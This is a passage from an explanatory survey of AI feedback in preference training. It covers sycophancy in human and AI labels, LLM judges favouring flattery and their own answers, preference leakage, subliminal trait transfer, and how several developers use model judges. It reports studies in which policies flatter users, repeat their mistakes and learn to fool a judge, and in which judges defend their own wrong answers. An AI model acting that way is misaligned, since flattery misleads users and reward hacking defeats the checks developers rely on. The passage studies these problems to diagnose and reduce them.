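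Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of an answer winning, other things being equal. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature, including assertiveness, changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so a confident tone had at most a modest effect on these labels. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also used Anthropic's data and report that features such as length have weak effects on their own but matter in combination.

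The regression could not separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, then place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this method to Anthropic's data, to votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

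| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share choosing the more agreeable answer when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

People's preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When a user made a valid factual claim, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than they rejected it, in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral claims, the margin was 23 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in Anthropic's data, but 2 points against agreement in Community Alignment. The level of sycophancy in human labels therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks of them.

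These figures depend on how a language model judged agreeableness, but its judgements matched the researchers' majority verdict on 92 percent of 299 test cases, and results from two other graders had the same overall direction.

Reinforcement learning can amplify even a 59 percent preference. If the preference model attributed all of that preference to agreeableness, the theoretical optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35. A good preference model would attribute part of the 59 percent to other qualities of the winning answers.

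#### From the labels to Claude 2

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. This preference model was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time.

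The test was demanding because each persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another Anthropic preference model, and such selection rewards tricks. Crowdworkers without internet access did not reliably resist the persuasive answers either, and they did worse on harder misconceptions.

The effect on policies was mixed. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning, so the preference model cannot be the only cause. The human labels seem a more likely source than the AI labels because they covered helpfulness, but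 nobody trained a version without them, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

### AI judges that reward agreement

Written principles can also introduce sycophancy without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, yet the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. For comparison, each value also had a rubric that prioritised its opposite.

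The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge's scores as the reward, once for each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9 percent for one trained with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the policy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

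Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched for values likely to produce this effect. With 20 values drawn at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training on a well-meant principle can produce a policy that flatters, but not how often this happens in practice.

The 3 points can't be compared with the margins in the human datasets to decide which source of labels is more sycophantic, because they describe a policy's answers, whereas the margins describe choices between existing answers. This experiment also had no separate preference model.

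### Length, lists and vague claims

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made a more direct comparison by having people, preference models and language models acting as judges compare the same pairs of answers. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to contain more of it, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

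The preference models chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. People also liked lists, so the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15 percent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

The conflict rate averaged 39.4 percent across all five features. Some of that is ordinary disagreement, since InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another on 27 percent of comparisons. The rates for jargon and vagueness are too high for ordinary disagreement to explain.

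The preference models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, roughly half the time, while the three language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. A preference model trained on labels from such judges might well learn to reward flattery more than one trained on human labels, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train such a model.

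They did look for where the preference models' biases came from. All four models were trained on Skywork v0.2, which merges several public preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one answer contained a list, that answer had won 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a preference model and −0.12 for people.

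Style and quality tend to go together in ordinary answers, which probably explains both this result and that of Zhou and colleagues, whose small preference model relied on style far more than GPT-4o, the model that had labelled its data. Rewriting breaks that connection, so people stop favouring the feature while the preference model continues to. Some of the bias towards style therefore comes from compressing judgements into a small scoring network, and changing who makes the judgements would not remove that part.

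### Self-preference

A feedback model may also favour its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries that people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote of 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its own summaries with the others', in both orders to offset position bias.

There were no human ratings of quality, but the models' judgements of one another's summaries give some evidence of self-preference. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own summaries 0.6 against GPT-4's. If both judged quality by the same standard, the two numbers would add up to one. For every pair of models, the sum was greater than one, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries.

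Models can often recognise their own text. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell roughly in proportion. In another test, the researchers told the models who had written each summary, and sometimes swapped the names. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name. On the other, the swap made no clear difference. Self-recognition therefore probably contributes to self-preference, but these results do not prove it.

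#### When the preference is justified

A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, whose answers can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Stronger models chose themselves more often, and usually with good reason. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics question was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right about 97 percent of the time.

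But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86 percent of the time on mathematics and 73 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions. The two results are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose that, in 100 pairs with exactly one right answer, the model's own answer is right in 95. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, then 96 percent of its choices of its own answer are justified, even though it has rejected four of the five correct answers from the other source.

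The 86 percent figure may have little to do with authorship. A model that made a mistake while solving a problem is likely to repeat it while judging, and would then accept the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. To isolate self-preference, Chen and colleagues would have needed to show the judge its own wrong answer in another model's words. But either cause has the same result for a developer who relies on the labels.

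Both studies measured only the labels. Whether a preference model learns self-preference from the labels depends on which model wrote each answer. In Constitutional AI, one model wrote both answers in a pair, so the feedback model could not favour one because of its authorship, although it might still have favoured the answer closer to its own style. The risk is greater in datasets that mix answers from several models, if the feedback model is one of them. Its own answers would then win too often, and the preference model could learn to reward their style.

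### Preference leakage between related models

A policy can also acquire a feedback model's style by imitation. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers, and may then use the stronger model as a judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a judge favours the model trained on its answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned one copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two standard benchmarks.

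Their leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under two judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60 percent of the time when GPT-4o is the judge and 40 percent of the time when Gemini is. The average is 50 percent, so the teacher's verdict is 20 percent above it. Gemini's student gets the same 20 percent advantage from Gemini, and the leakage score is the mean of the two. The scores in the main experiment, averaged over both benchmarks, were:

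| Student | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 16.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.9% | 21.9% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 come from different developers, yet when compared with each other, neither showed much extra favour to its own student. The score measures only differences between judges, so a score near zero could mean that both are neutral or that they share a bias. If both favoured long, heavily formatted answers, for instance, students that wrote such answers would gain equally from either judge.

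Li and colleagues found higher scores for the smallest student models they tried, and the score rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. They suggest that small models mostly learn repeated surface features, such as format, which a related judge then rewards.

The experiment measured judges' verdicts on trained students, so its results apply most directly to evaluation. A developer who trains a policy on GPT-4o's labels and then reports a win rate judged by GPT-4o is likely to overstate the improvement. Experiments with human evaluators, such as Lee and colleagues', therefore deserve more weight. The same favouritism could affect training labels if the policy first learned from the feedback model's own answers. A preference model trained on those labels would then reward the policy for continuing to answer like the feedback model.

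### Values from the pretrained model

In both RLHF and RLAIF, a preference model is shaped by its labels and by the existing leanings of the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open preference models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 variations of questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever.

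The next test used a psychological word list that sorts words into agency (such as success, ability and freedom) and communion (such as love, family and friendship). Preference models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. For a question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. On average, five of the ten top-scoring words for a Gemma-based model were about communion and none were about agency. For a Llama-based model, 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 about agency.

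In one case the same developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same data, and the top answers were still variations of "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models' probabilities for these words, before and after instruction training.

#### How much data it takes to remove them

To test whether preference data remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own preference models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. Across datasets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller with more data, and removing most of the difference on these words took roughly 100,000 comparisons.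 A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

Another research group's preference models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, the group's training method deliberately preserves the original model's ability to write, and may also preserve its values.

By that standard, many projects have had too few labels. Lee and colleagues' dialogue datasets had a little over 40,000 training comparisons each, whereas Constitutional AI used about 318,000. But the figure of 100,000 comes from two small models and one contrast between values, and may be quite different for other models or values. The tests also used mostly one-word answers, and nobody trained a policy against these preference models to see whether it talked more about freedom or love.

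AI feedback makes 100,000 extra labels affordable, which should help to reduce the biases the preference model inherited. But those labels reflect the feedback model's values, so they move the preference model towards that model's leanings rather than people's. If both models come from the same family, they probably share the inherited bias, and the labels may do little to correct it. Christian and colleagues found little difference between training on two separate collections of preference data, but they did not compare human labels with labels from particular feedback models, so the effect of using the same family remains a guess.

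### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

The biases described so far are visible in the text the judge prefers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge can also pass on a preference unrelated to the text it scores. Two small language models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, served as students and wrote meaningless text. Their only reward was the score from a judge that preferred a particular animal. Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

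They planned 48 experimental settings, excluded two because the students' output failed a validity check, and detected a shift towards the judge's animal in 17. They detected none in the rest, though some may have occurred. The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 percent, and in several settings the animal the student named hardly changed. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the shift disappeared. They detected no transfer when the judges came from the other student's model family.

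Kim and Choi report that some undesirable dispositions also appeared in the students' answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a judge's preference can pass to a 7-billion-parameter model through preference labels alone.

Kim and Choi used the judge's scores directly, and Magistrali and colleagues trained the student directly on the labels, so neither study tested a separate preference model. A preference model might filter out such a trait, because it learns broad patterns from a limited number of labels and could treat a faint, meaningless one as noise. It might instead pass the trait on, because a network built from the same base model as the judge may pick it up easily. No published experiment shows which happens, and the tests on small students are weak evidence about models of the size that developers deploy.

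### How well the proposed remedies work

Using a feedback model from a different family than the policy has the most support. Kim and Choi detected no transfer across families, and Li and colleagues report more leakage between more closely related models. But this only addresses biases specific to one family. Bharadwaj and colleagues used judges from three companies, and as a group these judges still favoured flattering and vague answers more than people did. A developer who replaced one judge with another might therefore remove self-preference but not the bias towards flattery.

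Combining several judges has the same limit, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share. If one of three judges favours its own style by 12 percentage points and the other two don't, averaging their labels reduces the bias to 4 points. If all three favour flattering answers by 12 points, the average does too. None of these studies compared the biases of a preference model trained on a single judge's labels with those of one trained on a mixed panel's labels, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

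Human audits can find biases that all the judges share, provided the auditors check for those biases. Suppose the feedback model picks the longer answer 60 percent of the time and people would pick it 50 percent of the time. With 100 audited pairs, the estimate of the human figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the audit could easily miss the difference. With 1,000 pairs, the uncertainty falls to about 3 points, but the audit would cost between $1,000 and more than $10,000 by Lambert's estimates.

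A random sample is also inefficient when a bias affects only some comparisons. If users state a mistaken belief in 5 percent of conversations, 1,000 random pairs contain about 50 useful ones. Building pairs that differ in one feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, requires far fewer pairs. With 100 pairs per feature, they found a clear difference between people and AI judges on flattery. Chen and colleagues suggest concentrating human review on tasks that the feedback model itself performs badly. They did not test this, but it seems sensible given how often strong models defended their own errors.

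Human auditors have biases too. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers were less reliable on the hardest misconceptions, so auditors like them would approve some of the AI's mistaken labels. Letting auditors look up facts, or using experts, would probably help more than adding untrained raters.

Some other remedies have had direct tests:

- Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to the training data in which the padded, vague or flattering version loses. After further training on these, the preference models' conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average difference between how often models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench held up.
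- Chen and colleagues had judges reason before giving a verdict. This made them less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and models trained for long reasoning improved the most.
- Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 preference model scored it. The answers it then selected were less sycophantic, without any retraining. On the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified preference model still selected a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time from 4,096 attempts, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

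The first approach modifies the preference model itself and would work with either source of labels. But it requires the developer to know which bias to look for, and an auditor could not detect a trait like the one Kim and Choi describe by reading the text. They propose measuring how closely a judge's scores match the student's own tendencies before training starts, which gave some warning in their experiments of where a trait would spread. Developers could also test the finished policy for unexpected preferences, though this too can only find preferences that someone thinks to test for.

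## What developers report about deployed models

Developers' accounts of how they trained their products show whether AI judgements matter outside research, and whether developers still train a preference model on those judgements and use it to train the policy.

Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, had a separate preference model. According to Sharma, Tong and colleagues, it learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, as in Constitutional AI. In *Lecture 7* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls Constitutional AI Anthropic's post-training method for the Claude models and the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. Claude 2's training setup is three years old, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic trains Claude today.

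According to Lambert, AI feedback became the default after early debates over whether it worked. He thinks synthetic data became reliable enough for post-training only with models as capable as GPT-4, released in 2023. Anthropic's 2022 results don't fit this date easily. Perhaps picking the less harmful of two answers takes a less capable model than the other tasks models now do to produce synthetic data, such as writing whole training examples.

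Two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, have since described reinforcement learning in which a language model's evaluation is itself the reward.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

Moonshot introduced a "self-critique rubric reward" with *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with one trillion parameters. The model evaluates its own output against written criteria. Moonshot used this reward for open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, and combined it with automatic checks on other tasks.

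The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader version. Rules still supply the reward wherever a task has a checkable solution. For general tasks, the reward comes from generative reward models, and Moonshot wants these to make fine-grained evaluations rather than just pass or fail an answer. They assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, the look of the output and how strictly it follows instructions. For each problem, the policy writes several answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

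Moonshot also applies these judges to work that has already passed an automatic check, including the output of coding and search agents. Suppose the policy writes four versions of a program and three pass every test. A rule based on the tests gives those three the same reward, so training can't favour one over another. A judge can still rank the version that follows the user's layout instructions higher.

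Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics, suited to different tasks, to make the judges harder to exploit. This should help against tricks that satisfy only one rubric, but it probably helps less against a judge's own biases. A judge biased towards flattery, for example, may reward it under rubrics for both helpfulness and relevance.

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot built a supervised fine-tuning dataset from candidate answers generated by earlier Kimi models and in-house expert models, combining human annotation with several rounds of verification. In at least one case, the judge is also a Kimi model, since Kimi K2 is the verifier for synthetic visual puzzles. K2.5 started from a K2 checkpoint, so the judge and the policy are closely related. Li, Sun and colleagues found that related models can favour one another's answers, although there is less room for this with a puzzle that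 has a definite solution than with an essay.

Moonshot announced a newer model, Kimi K3, in July and said a technical report would follow (Kimi, 2026), so its current practice may differ from the K2.5 practice described here.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek has gone further in merging the judge with the policy, and dropped the conventional preference model for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) separates tasks that are easy to verify, which rules and test cases can score, from tasks that are hard to verify. Developers traditionally used RLHF for the hard-to-verify tasks, but DeepSeek says this requires extensive human annotation.

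The replacement is a generative reward model that uses rubrics to evaluate the policy's output. The policy itself is this reward model, so one network both writes and scores the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek trains V4's judging directly, unlike in the experiments on self-grading. When Ye and colleagues had a policy grade its own medical answers, the grader changed only as a side effect of learning to answer better.

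Training a judge with reinforcement learning requires some way to tell a good verdict from a bad one. DeepSeek does not say how it does this, but it probably uses human annotations, because it credits the method with "superior performance with only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It gives no number for "minimal". If this reading is right, people still set the standard, but their labels are used to train the policy itself to judge rather than a separate network to score.

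Tamber and colleagues' privacy experiment makes this plausible, since a few human opinions were enough to make an untrained judge useful. DeepSeek also describes the scoring as "highly robust", but the published evidence supports this claim less well, because Liu, Yu and colleagues' policy learned to fool a reasoning judge. Using the same network as policy and judge might make this problem worse, because the policy is well placed to produce answers that it would score highly. It might also help, since the judge improves along with the policy.

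#### How the judgements reach the released model

DeepSeek uses these rewards to train specialist models for different domains, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then trains the single model it releases to imitate more than ten of these specialists, in a step called on-policy distillation. This step replaced the previous pipeline's mixed reinforcement learning stage, so a judge's score apparently influences the released model only through the specialists.

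In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token along the way. Training reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. In the simplest version, which Lambert sets out in his lecture, each token that the student writes earns a reward of

$$\log \frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

where $a$ is the token, $s$ is the text before it, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the reward is $\log 3 = 1.1$. With the probabilities the other way round, it is −1.1. DeepSeek found that estimates from single tokens were noisy and often made training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

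There is no preference model and no verdict in this step, but the judge's standard still comes through. Suppose a specialist has reached the optimum of the usual objective, so that $\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the judge's score. Substituting this into the divergence for a given prompt gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + c(x)$$

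where $c(x)$ does not depend on the student $\pi$. Minimising the left side is therefore the same as maximising the judge's score minus the KL penalty. A student that copies such a specialist perfectly ends up where training against the specialist's judge would have taken it, including any bias that the judge rewarded. Real specialists stop short of this optimum and the student learns from many of them, so the equivalence is only approximate in practice.

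### A judge that gives hints

AI judgements can also train a model without any ranking or score. Lambert describes the method behind Composer 2.5, a model from the coding company Cursor. A judge checks the model's attempts at a task against a list of common bugs. When it finds one, it inserts a hint into the text at that point. The model then learns to continue without the hint as it would have with it.

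If the model edits a file it has not read, for example, the hint might be to read the file first, which makes that action much more likely. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. The hint shows where the attempt went wrong and how to fix it, whereas a score would show only that the whole attempt was poor. The method relies on the model already knowing how to act on the hint, so it brings out an existing ability, much as Young suggests a constitution brings out existing values.

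The accounts of the four models compare as follows:

| Developer and model | Described in | Who or what judges open-ended work | How the judgement trains the policy | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Sharma and colleagues, 2023 | People for helpfulness, a feedback model for harmlessness | Through a separate preference model | Comparing answers for helpfulness |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, February 2026 | Generative reward models with several rubrics | As a reward, alongside automatic checks | Annotation for the fine-tuning data; amount not given |
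| DeepSeek, V4 | *DeepSeek-V4*, June 2026 | The policy itself, guided by rubrics | As a reward for specialists, which the final model then imitates | A "minimal" set of annotations; number not given |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | Lambert's lecture, 2026 | A judge with a list of common bugs | Through hints, with no score | Not described in the lecture |

Moonshot and DeepSeek both stopped using the single score from a conventional preference model for open-ended work, but kept some human input. Lambert suggests that specialised judges are rare in documented training recipes because leading models have already been trained so much in judging that a developer seldom needs another judge, unless the task depends on private data.

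### Why the reports cannot establish cause

A technical report is good evidence that a developer used a method and still produced a capable model. To show that the method made the model better, the developer would have to train a second version without it and compare the two. DeepSeek claims superior performance without describing such a comparison with a conventional preference model.

Comparing V4 with its predecessor doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture, the training data and the final stage of training. Much of the improvement appeared before any judge was involved. Straight after pretraining, the larger V4 model scored 73.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 65.5 percent for V3.2. On short factual questions, the score rose from 28.3 to 55.2 percent. These tests have answer keys and measure little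 of what a preference model is meant to improve, but they show how much of a new model's advantage can come from other changes.

Other rewards make a judge's effect even harder to isolate. Moonshot uses a training method called Toggle that alternates between rewarding the model normally and penalising correct but overlong solutions. If a policy's answers become shorter, an observer can't tell whether a judge preferred brevity or the length limit caused the change. Moonshot tested Toggle separately on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and output fell by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss of performance. Moonshot's description of the generative reward models includes no similar test.

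A fair test of DeepSeek's choice would train two copies of the same specialist model on the same prompts, with the same amount of computation. One copy would judge its own answers, while the other would learn from a preference model trained on the same human annotations. People would then compare the two copies' answers.

Some of a model's behaviour may come from another developer's training. Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, so it began with the behaviour that Moonshot's judges had rewarded. A policy can also pick up another model's preferences by training on its answers, before the developer's own judges score anything. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that K3 comes close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but trails them in independent tests of cyber skills and in mathematics. This could suggest that K3 learned from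 a stronger model's outputs, though that is only a suspicion.

### How little human preference data is public

Outside researchers could run the missing comparisons if they had the human labels. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of such data are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. The exact balance between human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown.

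Part of the reason is commercial. Data companies' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data, and the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert suspects that some of this advantage comes from knowing what users ask and how they react, not only from the labels that developers buy. Products such as ChatGPT have shown users two answers and asked which is better. Outsiders generally can't tell whether a company trains on these choices or uses them only to evaluate its models.

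Older public datasets are an imperfect replacement. Lee and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Williams all used comparisons that OpenAI or Anthropic had released years earlier, with answers written by much weaker models. Lambert explains in his book that preference data work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models writes in its own way. Even if DeepSeek published every human annotation behind V4, a researcher training a different model would probably need to collect new ones.

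AI labels are much easier to reproduce than human labels. Anyone with the answers, the principles and access to the feedback model can generate them again for a small fraction of the price. Researchers outside the large companies can therefore afford to compare one kind of AI feedback with another, as Sharma, Keh and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues, did without buying human labels. Comparing AI feedback with fresh human feedback on a current model costs far more, and many new teams leave out human preference data altogether.
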